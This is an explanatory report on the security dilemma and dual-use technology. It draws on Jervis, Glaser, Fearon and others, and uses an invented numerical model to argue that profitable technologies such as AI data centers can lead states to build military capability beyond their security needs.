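# Dual-use technology and security competition: why states may keep building past their security needs

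## What are security-seeking states, greedy states and dual-use technologies?

Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military uses. They make it harder for one state to tell whether another is building up its strength for protection or for attack, which is an old problem in the study of international relations.

Suppose a state builds a hundred new missile silos. They have no civilian use and earn nothing, and the money for them could have gone to schools, roads or tax cuts. If the state already had enough missiles to deter any likely attacker, its rivals have good reason to ask what the extra hundred are for. Now suppose the state instead builds a hundred data centers, the large halls of computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Those computers can search for new drugs and answer customers' questions, but they can also pick out targets in satellite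 photographs. A rival can't tell from the buildings whether the state wants them only for the income or is preparing to coerce its neighbors.

### Anarchy and the security dilemma

States live in what scholars call anarchy. In *Fear Factor* (2024), an essay for Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Charles Glaser explains that anarchy here means the lack of an authority above states to protect them from one another and enforce their agreements, not chaos. A state that fears attack must therefore provide its own defense.

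A security dilemma arises when steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. John Herz, who coined the term in 1950, argued that states gather power to escape the power of others, which leaves the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) compares this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. States can seldom protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any other country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

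A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, illustrates the reasoning. In it, W. G. Nicholson weighed extending a railway toward Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage, while if only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, the two advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. Nicholson favored building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which would have cost nothing.

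The superpowers did something similar in the second half of the Cold War, when both put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. According to Glaser, both wanted more security, but both would have been more secure if neither had done so, because the new missiles made America's land-based missile force more vulnerable and worsened relations.

### When the dilemma is severe and when it is mild

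Anarchy is constant, but states do not always live in fear of one another. Jervis explained the difference with two variables.

One is the balance between offense and defense. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. This depends partly on how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. Suppose fifty cents offsets a dollar. A state that faces $100 million of new attacking forces can then restore its safety for $50 million. If that alarms the rival, it can respond for $25 million, and the race dies out. If it takes two dollars to offset one, each response is twice as large as the move that provoked it. The balance also matters in crises, because a state that expects war has a reason to start it when attacking is better than waiting. George Washington University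 (2012), in a summary of Glaser's later theory, lists great distance and capable nuclear forces as conditions that favor defense and allow a weaker state to hold off a stronger one.

The other variable is whether outsiders can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Fixed guns in a line of forts, for example, are no use for invading a neighbor. Where such differences exist, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, peaceful states can recognize each other, and a state that starts buying weapons for attack reveals its intentions. Diplomats between the world wars doubted that the distinction existed. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish delegate to the disarmament talks, thought that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel gives this doubt some support, since it relied on anti-aircraft weapons, which look clearly defensive. Jervis conceded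 that no clean definition is possible but held that one can often still judge whether a weapon helps the attacker more than the defender.

Together the variables give four situations.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive arms** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | The dilemma remains, but in a milder form. States of similar strength may all be fairly safe at once. |
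| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but an attack may succeed. Purchases of offensive arms give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no need of offensive arms, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case, but that it would have been doubly stable if leaders had understood their own technology. Machine guns and trenches already favored the defender, yet the generals planned for quick victories. States' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can therefore matter as much as the balance itself.

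Jervis placed most of history in the upper right of the table, where defense is stronger but offensive and defensive arms look alike. Rivals can then learn little about a state's aims from the kinds of weapons it buys, but they can still learn something from how much it spends on them. He warned that a heavily armed state may be a frightened one that would disarm if others treated it gently, but he still counted the level of arms spending as important evidence. Dual-use technology could make that evidence unreliable.

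### Two kinds of state

So far this report has used "peaceful" and "aggressor" loosely. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser objected to the usual words, "expansionist" and "aggressive", because they don't distinguish between two reasons for expanding. A state may take territory because it is afraid, or because it wants the territory. Jervis gives an example of a state that attacked out of fear. In 1799 the French government wanted no new conquests, but it attacked because it believed that only an offensive could break up the coalition against it.

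A security-seeking state, which Jervis calls a status-quo state, would be content with what it has if it were safe. A greedy state would accept losses or run risks to expand even if it were already safe. Glaser's book *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) is built on this distinction and the security dilemma. The labels describe motives, and nobody can test what a real government would still want if it had nothing to fear. Glaser also allows that a state may be both greedy and insecure.

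Security-seeking and greedy states call for different treatment. Glaser's Foreign Affairs essay gives deterrence as the standard prescription for a greedy state, which means building up military advantages and leaving no doubt about one's resolve. The same buildup can make an insecure state feel even more threatened and bring on the conflict it was meant to prevent.

An observer can't be sure from a state's weapons alone whether it is greedy or wants only security. Glaser lists several reasons why a state that wants only security might buy offensive arms. Defense may be too expensive, or the state may need to rescue allies or win back ground lost in the opening weeks of a war. Greedy states also buy defensive arms, as Hitler did when he built a line of forts. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once those forts were built, the countries of Central Europe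 would see that France could not enter German territory and would rethink their foreign policies.

A greedy state, in Glaser's sense, wants to expand at the expense of others, gaining land, influence or obedience that another state loses. Wanting wealth does not by itself make a state greedy, because two countries can both become richer from the same technology. A government that funds chip factories in the hope of higher wages and better hospitals is not greedy, however rich it hopes to become. If wanting wealth counted as greed, every state would be greedy and the term would not distinguish between them. Some states have mixed aims. For example, a state may want to dominate a market partly for the profits and partly so that it can later threaten to cut off its customers. The second aim is greedy only if the state would pursue it even if it felt safe.

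### How much is enough

A state's security requirement is the level of capability it needs to deter or defeat attack, given what its rivals have. The requirement can rise suddenly when a rival fields a new division or missile, so a state that has met it may fall short again. The state's own ambitions can also raise it. Jervis observes that once Britain held India, it had to treat Russia as a neighbor.

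How much a state's security needs depend on its rival's forces varies with the type of weapon. Jervis considered two states that keep their nuclear missiles on submarines. These missiles are poorly suited to attacking the other side's submarines, so each state can decide how much retaliation would be enough to deter, add a safety margin, and largely ignore how many missiles the other has. Neither state can ignore the other's missile count if both have land-based missiles that can destroy each other in their silos.

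A state's security requirement is also partly subjective. Two governments that agree on every fact may still differ over how much they would spend for a little more safety and how hostile they think a rival is. Outsiders may also estimate a lower requirement than the state itself does. For example, President Barack Obama's administration moved more forces to East Asia in response to China's growing conventional strength. Glaser writes that China thought the American forces already there were sufficient for their stated purposes and saw the move as a sign of hostility.

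### Dual-use and general-purpose technology

*Syllabus*, a reading guide to AI and international security (Zwetsloot, 2018), gives two common definitions of dual-use technology. The narrower one covers technologies with both civilian and military purposes, while the broader one covers anything people can use for good or harm, including kitchen knives. The narrower definition is the useful one for questions about rival states. A technology's civilian value is its worth to a state apart from any military use, and it varies greatly among dual-use technologies.

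A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the steam engine, improves many sectors of an economy at once and itself keeps improving. Many dual-use technologies are much narrower. For example, night-vision goggles have civilian buyers, but no country's growth depends on them.

Zwetsloot classes AI as dual-use under both definitions, notes its large commercial value, and reports that people often compare it to steam and electricity. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, describes AI in military use as more an ingredient than a weapon, because engineers build it into tanks, aircraft, submarines, command centers and supply systems. He adds that commercial demand drives AI development, whereas armed forces led the development of most earlier military technologies.

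### The argument in three steps

Weapons cost money that a government could spend on something its citizens would rather have, so a state that wants only security has no reason to keep paying for them once it feels safe. Jervis expected the security dilemma to be milder when pressing domestic needs raise the opportunity cost of arms, and more severe when a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake. Civilian value weakens the restraint on spending in much the same way as that complex does, but with far more money behind it. Nicholson's railway was a bad bargain if both sides built because he counted it purely as an expense. If freight revenue had covered its costs, Britain would have had reason to build it whatever Russia did. Most thinking about arms races assumes that arming is necessary but takes resources from other things. Zwetsloot argues that this trade-off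 plausibly need not exist for at least some applications of AI, since the investment can bring in more than it costs.

When a technology is also profitable, a state can keep developing it past its security needs. A state that builds only weapons stops when it is safe enough, but one that builds something profitable stops only when the next unit no longer makes money. That point may be far beyond what defense requires, and the state then accumulates military capability as a by-product, without anyone in the government having decided to seek it. This holds only to the extent that civilian progress adds to military strength. A rival that responds will also raise the first state's security needs, so what began as surplus may come to look necessary.

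Governments have long treated military effort with no other explanation as a sign of bad intentions. Jervis notes that a new transport route alarms the neighbors more if it has no commercial value. In January 1939 Mussolini assured Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked of further armaments, "what then did she want them for?" It was a good question because tanks have so few uses outside war. A state building data centers can easily answer it by pointing to their civilian uses. A greedy state can give that answer as readily as a security-seeking one, so the answer doesn't help rivals tell which kind of state they face.

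Glaser argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that a state that cannot read its rival's motives has no logical reason to assume the worst and should leave its estimate of those motives unchanged. But the state may still respond to what the rival's technology could do, without changing that estimate. Kot (2025), in *Dual-use security dilemma and the U.S.-China AI technology race*, centers his account on distinguishability, the ease with which an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. He argues that where distinguishability is low, states take competitive measures to guard against possible military use.

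## When does a state that wants only security stop building?

A state that wants only security stops buying weapons when the next one would cost more than the extra safety is worth. Political scientists and economists call this trade-off "guns versus butter", where guns stand for military power and butter for everything else the same money could buy. A technology that provides both weakens the reason to stop, and a little mathematics shows by how much.

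### Guns versus butter

Lewis Richardson's 1919 model, one of the first formal models of an arms race, left this choice out. In his equations, each state automatically builds at a rate that depends on how threatened it feels and how strongly its population resists the expense.

Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) treats arming as a budget decision. Two states repeatedly divide a limited income between military power and the things they value for their own sake, and each decides whether to attack the other. Powell found conditions under which neither attacks, and showed that one of the peaceful outcomes is better for both states than all the others.

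*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) describes a range of arms levels at which the two states in Powell's model can stay at peace. Below that range, one state could arm quickly and win. Above it, arms leave both states so little to live on that they would rather fight at even odds than carry on. Peace costs least at the bottom of the range, and neither state gains any safety by arming beyond that point.

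Arms don't accumulate in Powell's model, so Fearon compares it to a decision about how many soldiers to employ each year. Ships and missiles last longer than a year, and in Fearon's own model arms never wear out. In each period, two states each decide whether to build one more unit of arms. Each state then sees what the other has built and decides whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least *m* times as many units as the defender, and fails otherwise.

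Starting from nothing, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other stood still. Fearon shows that each state stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the ratio of forces needed to win. If *m* is 3, each state builds one unit and stops, because a second would give it only a two-to-one advantage. If *m* is 1.5, each builds three, and if *m* is 1.1, each builds eleven. The closer *m* is to 1, the more they build before stopping, and at 1 they never stop.

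Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, also find that deterrence takes few of a state's resources when defense has a large advantage, and more as the advantage shifts toward offense. But they argue that states' welfare falls and then partly recovers during this shift, whereas most earlier writers expected it only to fall.

Both states in the simplest version of Fearon's model are at least a little greedy. If conquest were worth less to them than the cost of building, neither would arm, because there would be nobody to deter. Fearon also considers a state that wants only security facing a greedy one. If the security-seeking state were certain to arm, the greedy state would have no reason to build an army it could never use. But then the security-seeking state would have no reason to arm either. Neither can be fully predictable, so each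 arms with some probability.

In one of Fearon's numerical examples, the race ends about 98.6 percent of the time with the security-seeking state building one unit and the greedy state building none. It leads to war about 0.2 percent of the time. When such races end peacefully, the security-seeking state has at least as many arms as the greedy one, and usually more, because it needs to deter the greedy state.

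### Why the cost of arms matters

States rarely know each other's motives, so Fearon also works out what happens when each state can only estimate the chance that the other is greedy. He starts the two states with one unit each, in conditions where two greedy states would stop at two. A security-seeking state then builds a second unit if

chance that the rival is greedy > *c*(1 − *δ*) / (*δvp*).

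Here *c* is the cost of a unit and *v* is the state's income in each period. The discount factor *δ* is the weight the state gives to the next period compared with this one, and *p* is the chance that a state with two units defeats a state with one. Suppose a unit costs half a period's income, *δ* is 0.85 and *p* is two thirds. The threshold is then about 13 percent, so a state saves its money if it sees a 10 percent chance that its rival is greedy and builds if it sees a 20 percent chance.

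The cost *c* is in the numerator, so cheaper arms lower the threshold. If arms cost nothing, the threshold is zero, and Fearon notes that security seekers "should just arm irrespective of their beliefs". Greedy states build too, so neither side learns anything from the other's building. Fearon concludes that arming must cost something for this simple version of the security dilemma to be a dilemma. Explaining the dilemma without that cost requires a further argument, for example that arming makes the rival more hostile or more likely to strike first.

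Expensive arms can also lead to war. Two states that expect a long and costly buildup may prefer to fight at the start to avoid paying for it. Upkeep adds to the temptation, since the winner of a war no longer has to maintain forces to deter the loser. Fearon developed this point in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arguing that arming to deter an attack makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for it, which in turn intensifies the rivalry.

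A technology that covered its own costs would remove this motive for war, because peace would no longer make either side poorer. But it might create another motive if the rival's factories or data centers were worth capturing. Civilian value therefore has a less clear effect on the risk of war than on how much states build.

### When the investment pays for itself

Zwetsloot suggests that some applications of AI may avoid the trade-off between military spending and civilian goods. If so, spending more on the military uses of those applications would leave a state with more civilian goods. He raises this as a caveat in a reading guide and does not model it. He still expects parts of the older theory to apply to AI, and Fearon's paper is the first reading on his list.

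In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on technology races, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that building more weapons brings diminishing returns. If two navies have a hundred ships each, one more ship changes the balance much less than if each had one. Nuclear warheads are an extreme case, because a state that can destroy its enemy even after absorbing an attack gains no material advantage from being able to do so twice, so the race can stop. Stafford and Trager expect returns to AI to fall more slowly, because new technology also brings new income and new abilities, in uses that range from defense to grading homework. They conclude that "more is better" to a greater degree with AI than in traditional arms races.

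Building for profit also doesn't fit the usual way of judging a buildup. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether arming is a state's best way to protect its security and other vital interests. If its circumstances require a buildup, arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. An unnecessary buildup makes the state less safe, and Glaser considers races of this kind dangerous. A government that funds data centers for the income may be choosing well for its citizens while building more than its security requires. It could also become less safe, depending on how its rivals respond.

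### A model with numbers

The model below is this report's own illustration. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, so only the pattern matters.

A state chooses a level of capability *x*, and its rival has *y*. The state's security requirement is

*R* = 10 + 0.5*y*.

The state needs 10 units of capability even if the rival has nothing, plus half a unit for each unit the rival has, as when fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of attacking forces. Call this requirement *R*. If the state's own capability, *x*, falls short of *R*, the danger causes it a loss of ½(*R* − *x*)². Large gaps are much more dangerous than small ones, so a shortfall of 2 causes a loss of 2, while a shortfall of 10 causes a loss of 50. Capability beyond *R* adds no security. Each unit of capability costs 4.

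Neither state wants to expand. Each chooses what is best for itself, taking the other's capability as given, and the model is in equilibrium when neither wants to change its choice. Unlike the states in Fearon's model, these states cannot attack, so the example covers how much states build but not how often they fight.

### Case 1: a pure weapon

Suppose the capability is something like a missile, with no civilian use. A state that is short by *R* − *x* gains about *R* − *x* in safety from one more small addition. It keeps building until that gain has fallen to the cost of a unit:

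*R* − *x* = 4, so *x* = *R* − 4.

The state stops 4 units short of its requirement because closing the remaining gap would take more spending than the added security is worth. Many real governments presumably do something similar when they accept a risk they could reduce by spending more.

Suppose the rival starts with nothing. The first state's requirement is 10, so it builds 6. That raises the rival's requirement to 13, and the rival builds 9. The first state now needs 14.5 and builds up to 10.5, and the rival then builds up to 11.25. Each step is half the size of the one before, and the two states settle at 12 units each, each with a requirement of 16.

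Each state now spends 48 on weapons and faces a danger worth 8, for a total loss of 56. If neither had built any weapons, each would have faced a danger worth 50 and spent nothing. The race has left both worse off, much as Nicholson's railway would have done if Britain and Russia had both built.

Together, the two states would do best with 4 units each, for a total loss of 48. But if the rival held to 4, the first state's requirement would be 12 and it would want to build 8. An agreement would therefore need a way to punish cheating. Many theorists have assumed that the other side could do this by arming again, but Fearon objects that a state that has fallen behind may be conquered before it can retaliate. In his model, then, the threat of renewed arming can't hold states below the level at which they would stop anyway.

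Restraint by one side still has some effect in Case 1. If the rival cuts its arsenal by 2 units, the first state's requirement falls by 1 and so does the number of weapons it wants.

### Case 2: a technology that also earns money

Now suppose the capability has civilian value. The first unit is worth about 12 to the economy, and each further unit is worth a little less because the state puts the technology to its best uses first. At level *x*, the civilian value of another unit is 12 − 0.25*x*.

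A state below its requirement now has two reasons to build. It continues until the civilian value of another unit and the safety it adds together equal the cost:

(12 − 0.25*x*) + (*R* − *x*) = 4.

Above the requirement another unit adds no safety, so the second term drops out. The state then continues until civilian value alone equals the cost:

12 − 0.25*x* = 4, so *x* = 32.

If both states are in this position, each builds 32 units. Against a rival with 32, each state needs 10 + 16 = 26 for security, so both have built 6 more than they need. Neither has a military reason for those 6 units. Each builds past 26 because the twenty-seventh unit is worth more than 5 to the economy and costs 4.

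The states also stop reacting to each other. If the rival cuts from 32 to 28, the first state's requirement falls from 26 to 24, but it still builds 32 because the cut hasn't changed what the technology earns. It would build 32 even if the rival gave up the technology altogether, so the rival can't encourage restraint by setting an example. The rival could also go up to 44 before the first state had any security reason to respond, so a modest expansion won't set off a race.

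Each state spends 128 and earns 256 in civilian value, for a net gain of 128. Stopping at 26 units would reduce that gain by only 4.5, because the last few units are barely profitable, but the state has no security reason to accept even this small loss. An agreement to build less would have made both states better off in Case 1, but in Case 2 both are already as safe as they want to be, so building less would only reduce their net gain.

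Both states have nearly three times the capability of Case 1, yet each feels safer. This result depends partly on the model's assumption that each state's beliefs about the other's motives stay fixed. If the rival read the 6 extra units as a sign of hostile plans, its requirement would go up.

### Case 3: one state has more to gain

Two economies seldom profit equally from the same technology. Suppose the first state is as before, but another unit is worth only 8 − 0.25*y* to the rival, which might have fewer firms able to use it. On commercial grounds alone the rival would stop where

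8 − 0.25*y* = 4, so *y* = 16.

But the first state has built 32, which puts the rival's requirement at 26. At 16 units the rival would be 10 short, so it keeps building until civilian value and added safety together equal the cost:

(8 − 0.25*y*) + (26 − *y*) = 4, so *y* = 24.

The rival builds 8 units more than its economy justifies and is still 2 units short of its requirement. Those 8 units cost 32 and bring in only 24, a net loss of 8. The first state's commerce leaves the rival 10 worse off in total, counting both that loss and the danger that remains.

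The first state's own requirement is 10 + 12 = 22, well below the 32 it already has, so it doesn't respond and the race ends after one step. From its point of view, it has only made a good investment. But the rival sees that the first state has 10 units more than it needs for defense, and has had to spend money it would rather have used for something else. The first state's commercial investment has created a security problem for the rival, though neither wants to expand.

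The first state would have to hold itself to 12 to bring the rival back to 16. It would lose 50 in commercial gains and fall short of its own requirement, to spare the rival a loss of 10. A smaller cut makes more sense. If the first state goes from 32 to 30, it loses 0.5 and the rival gains about 1.9, so the two could strike a bargain if the rival had something to offer in return.

| | First state builds | First state's requirement | Rival builds | Rival's requirement |
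|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: no civilian value** | 12 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
| **Case 2: equal civilian value** | 32 | 26 | 32 | 26 |
| **Case 3: rival gains less** | 32 | 22 | 24 | 26 |

### How much depends on the assumptions

The three cases assume that every unit of capability is militarily useful, which is too strong for most dual-use technology. A computer that schedules deliveries, for example, may do little for an army. Suppose only half of the first state's 32 units have military use. The rival then faces 16 units, and its requirement in Case 3 falls from 26 to 18. It builds 17.6, close to the 16 it wanted for commercial reasons, so the security problem almost disappears. The argument therefore depends heavily on how easily a state can convert civilian capability to military use.

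It also matters whose technology is hard to convert to military use. If only half of the rival's technology has military use too, each unit it builds closes only half as much of the gap. The rival then builds about 26 units, more than in the original Case 3, and remains about 5 units short. In practice it would probably buy ordinary weapons instead, which the model leaves out. Still, evidence that a technology has limited military use should reassure a rival less if the rival was relying on the same technology for its defense.

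The balance between offense and defense is at least as important. In the model, each unit one side builds raises the other side's requirement by 0.5. Suppose attack becomes easier and the figure rises to 0.8. In Case 2, each state then builds 40 against a requirement of 42. Civilian value still makes them build more than the 30 they would build of a pure weapon, but it no longer carries them past their security needs. They also respond to each other again, so a cut by one leads to a cut by the other. With these numbers, the two states build past their requirements for profit as long as the figure is below about 0.69. Above that, they are in an arms race partly funded by commerce.

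Civilian returns may also be lower than expected. If both states learn before they build that another unit is worth 8 − 0.25*x* rather than 12 − 0.25*x*, each builds about 18.7 units against a requirement of about 19.3, so the surplus disappears and security needs again determine how much they build. The rival in Case 3 benefits from the first state's lower returns, since it now builds about 19 units instead of 24. If the technology turns out to have no civilian value, both states are back in Case 1.

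The outcome is different if the bad news comes after both states have built 32 units. The construction money is already spent, so each state decides whether to keep a unit by comparing its earnings with its running cost. Suppose that 1 of the 4 units of cost is upkeep and the other 3 were for construction. Each state then keeps units up to the point where 8 − 0.25*x* = 1, or 28 units, which is still above the requirement of 24 created by the other side's 28. Neither would have built so much if it had known, and a state that expected large profits can end up with a lasting military surplus that never paid for itself. Further building would then be harder to explain, because the state could no longer point to the profits.

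## What else drives development past security needs?

Profit is only one reason a state might keep building after it is safe. Moon and Yeon, in *Clashes of techno-statecraft*, write that countries pursue technological superiority for "prosperity, security, and prestige". Prosperity amounts to civilian value. Security and prestige can also lead a state to build more than it needs for defense, as can competition among the companies that do much of the building. A rival has reason to care whether a state is building out of fear, greed or some other motive.

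### Economic strength becomes military strength later

A government may support an industry today because it expects its armed forces to depend on that industry in thirty years. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) gives historical grounds for taking this long view. It examines how armed forces adopted electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

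In 1896, when people expected electric weapons, one publication predicted that electric rays of destruction would revolutionize warfare, but the rays never arrived. Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, firing guns and, above all, communication. British radio intelligence, for example, tracked German submarines in the First World War. Electricity also strengthened armies through the factories that supplied them. Electric motors on individual machines made mass production possible, and American industry built more than 250,000 planes during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined.

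Adoption took a long time. American industry did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. The US Navy took about fifteen years to adopt radio fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

A state with a weak civilian industry could not catch up by spending more on its army. Before the First World War, the Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidized manufacturers. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported parts such as high-voltage transformers. When the war cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army had almost no working signals and little skill in encrypting messages. The Germans could read its marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

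Russia was poorer than Britain in most respects, so general backwardness might explain its trouble with electricity. To test this, Ding and Dafoe compared the two countries' submarines, which required only a small group of specialists. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It launched the world's first minelaying submarine in 1912, and one class of its submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, compared with fifteen sunk by British submarines there. The comparison makes general backwardness a less likely explanation, though Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of studying a single case of one general-purpose technology.

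Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies across many sectors than by dominating a few leading industries (summarized in Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he gave the example of Britain, which he thinks pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands during the Industrial Revolution because iron machinery gradually spread through its whole economy. Most accounts focus on cotton textiles instead. In a roundtable on the book (Drezner, Wei and colleagues 2025), the political scientist Daniel Drezner titled his review "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions".

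If Ding is right, a government that worries about its future strength has reason to spread the technology to hospitals, banks and farms as well as arms factories, with no obvious point at which to stop. *The innovation imperative*, the title of Kennedy and Lim's 2018 article on technology and the rivalry between the United States and China, describes this pressure well. A country that has grown by copying foreign technology must eventually develop its own to keep growing. If it stops growing, it will be weaker later, even if nobody threatens it now.

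Fear of depending on others also pushes states to build more. *Driven to Self-Reliance* describes the dilemma of a country that can build on the world's best innovations by using foreign technology, but may come to rely on suppliers it cannot trust. Russia's missing transformers illustrate this danger. A state that responds by making everything at home will duplicate capacity that already exists abroad, leaving the world with more of it than anyone planned.

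These are security motives, but they concern future needs that nobody can yet measure. Atkinson (2021), in *Time for a New National Innovation System for Security and Prosperity*, calls American leadership in commercial and defense technology "the best insurance against Chinese aggression". A greedy state planning a war for 2050 would have the same reason to build up its industry today.

The value of this insurance depends on how quickly a lead disappears. Drezner argued in 2019 that general-purpose technologies tend to reduce differences between countries, and another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, raised the same possibility for AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Ding and Dafoe would reply that it took more than buying one dynamo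 to electrify an army. Similarly, two countries may have equally good AI systems while one makes far better use of them.

The length of the delay is also uncertain. In an earlier draft of their article, Ding and Dafoe (2021) calculated that if AI followed the timetable of electricity, its most important military effects might not come until around the 2050s, though they acknowledged that countries may now adopt new technologies faster. *The Tech High Ground* (2026) argues that technological power is already turning "directly and rapidly" into geopolitical power.

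Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, offer some evidence for each side. They estimate that roughly one person in ten worldwide uses large AI models, though ChatGPT did not exist four years earlier. Electricity spread more slowly. But Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy whom they interviewed, thought that AI's military effect would depend mostly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a military that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Rapid civilian use is therefore weak evidence of rapid military use.

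### Nobody knows how much is enough

John Mearsheimer disputes the assumption that a state has a fixed security requirement it can build past. His book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) is the main statement of offensive realism. He starts from the anarchy described earlier and adds that every great power can hurt the others, that none can be certain what the others intend, and that each wants above all to survive. He concludes that the safest state is one much stronger than its rivals, so great powers look for chances to gain strength at one another's expense. He argues that they are satisfied only when they dominate their own region, since oceans make conquering the whole world almost impossible.

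Mearsheimer gives two reasons why a state can't settle for just enough power. It is hard to say how large an advantage over today's rivals would make a state safe, and harder still to say how large an advantage it will need in ten or twenty years. On this view, a state with 6 units more than a theorist thinks it needs is a little safer, so it hasn't built past its security needs. The difference between security-seeking and greedy states also matters little in practice, because fear makes both try to expand.

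Uncertainty can carry a state a long way even if a security requirement does exist. Take a state from the earlier model that buys a pure weapon at a cost of 4 per unit. It thinks its requirement is equally likely to be 16 or 46. If it knew that the requirement was 31, halfway between the two, it would build 27 units. Because it doesn't know, it builds 38. Above 16, another unit adds safety only if the higher figure is correct, so the state builds until

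½(46 − *x*) = 4, or *x* = 38.

The state builds 38 units because spare weapons only waste money, while a shortage is dangerous. If it turns out to need only 16, it has 22 to spare, even though it earned nothing from them and never wanted to expand. The effect shrinks quickly as the state becomes better informed. If the two possible requirements were 26 and 36, it would build 28, only one more than if it knew the figure was 31.

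AI seems closer to the first example than the second. None of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed was confident about predicting how AI would affect security. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. The paper lists basic open questions, such as whether computing power will become a decisive resource for nations. According to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

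Defensive realists, including Glaser and Kenneth Waltz, reply that spare weapons waste money and also alarm other states, which arm and form alliances in response. Germany's naval buildup before 1914 is a standard example. Britain responded by building more battleships than Germany and concentrating its fleet in home waters. It also settled its colonial disputes with France and then Russia, partly because of the German threat. Germany ended up with a much larger navy but in a worse position.

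In the earlier model, the defensive realists are right if the rival responds to each unit the first state adds by building more than two. Each unit the rival builds raises the first state's requirement by half a unit, so a response of one unit still leaves the first state half a unit safer, while a response of more than two leaves it less safe than if it had built nothing. Mearsheimer expects weak responses in many cases, because threatened states often wait for someone else to resist. The disagreement is therefore largely about how strongly rivals react, and a technology with obvious civilian uses may provoke a weaker reaction than a fleet of battleships.

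Either way, a state that builds because it can't tell how much is enough has a security motive. Offensive realists think the motive is also sound, while defensive realists think it often leads states to harm themselves.

### Status and domestic interests

Some projects make little sense as either defense or business. Lilach Gilady's *The Price of Prestige* (2018) compares them to luxury goods. The economist Thorstein Veblen observed that people buy some things because they are expensive, to show others what they can afford. Gilady argues that states do the same with space programs and with weapons they don't need and can't maintain. Where this is true, a rising price may not discourage a government, because a cheaper version would bring less prestige.

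In April 1961, eight days after the Soviet Union sent the first person into orbit, President John F. Kennedy asked his vice president in a memo whether any space program promised "dramatic results in which we could win". In November 1962, in a private conversation that he taped, he told the head of NASA, the American space agency, that he was "not that interested in space". He wanted to reach the moon first to show that the United States had started behind the Soviet Union and overtaken it.

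Security was part of the space race too. Soviet engineers had designed the rocket that launched Sputnik, the first satellite, as a long-range missile. But the rocket that took Americans to the moon had no use as a weapon. NASA's budget rose above 4 percent of federal spending in the mid-1960s and was already falling when astronauts landed in July 1969. The following year, NASA cancelled three later landings. A state that wanted the moon for its minerals or as a military base probably would not have cut back so soon after the first landing.

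The wish for status is usually neither a security motive nor a greedy one. Only one country can be first, but the others keep their territory and their freedom to decide their own affairs. The motive becomes greedy when the status a government wants is its neighbors' obedience. It is hard to say how much of AI development status explains. Moon and Yeon list prestige as one of three motives, but the list doesn't show how much each contributes. Drezner distinguishes general-purpose technology, which private companies dominate, from "prestige tech" such as space exploration, which has high fixed costs and is dominated by governments. AI has features of both, since private companies lead its development and the most capable systems are very expensive.

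Domestic interests can keep a program going even when the country as a whole gains nothing from it. A subsidy for chip factories may be worth billions to a few companies and cost each taxpayer very little, so the companies lobby hard and the taxpayers hardly notice. A senator may support the subsidy to get a factory in the home state, regardless of any concern about China, but competition with a foreign rival is still a useful argument for it.

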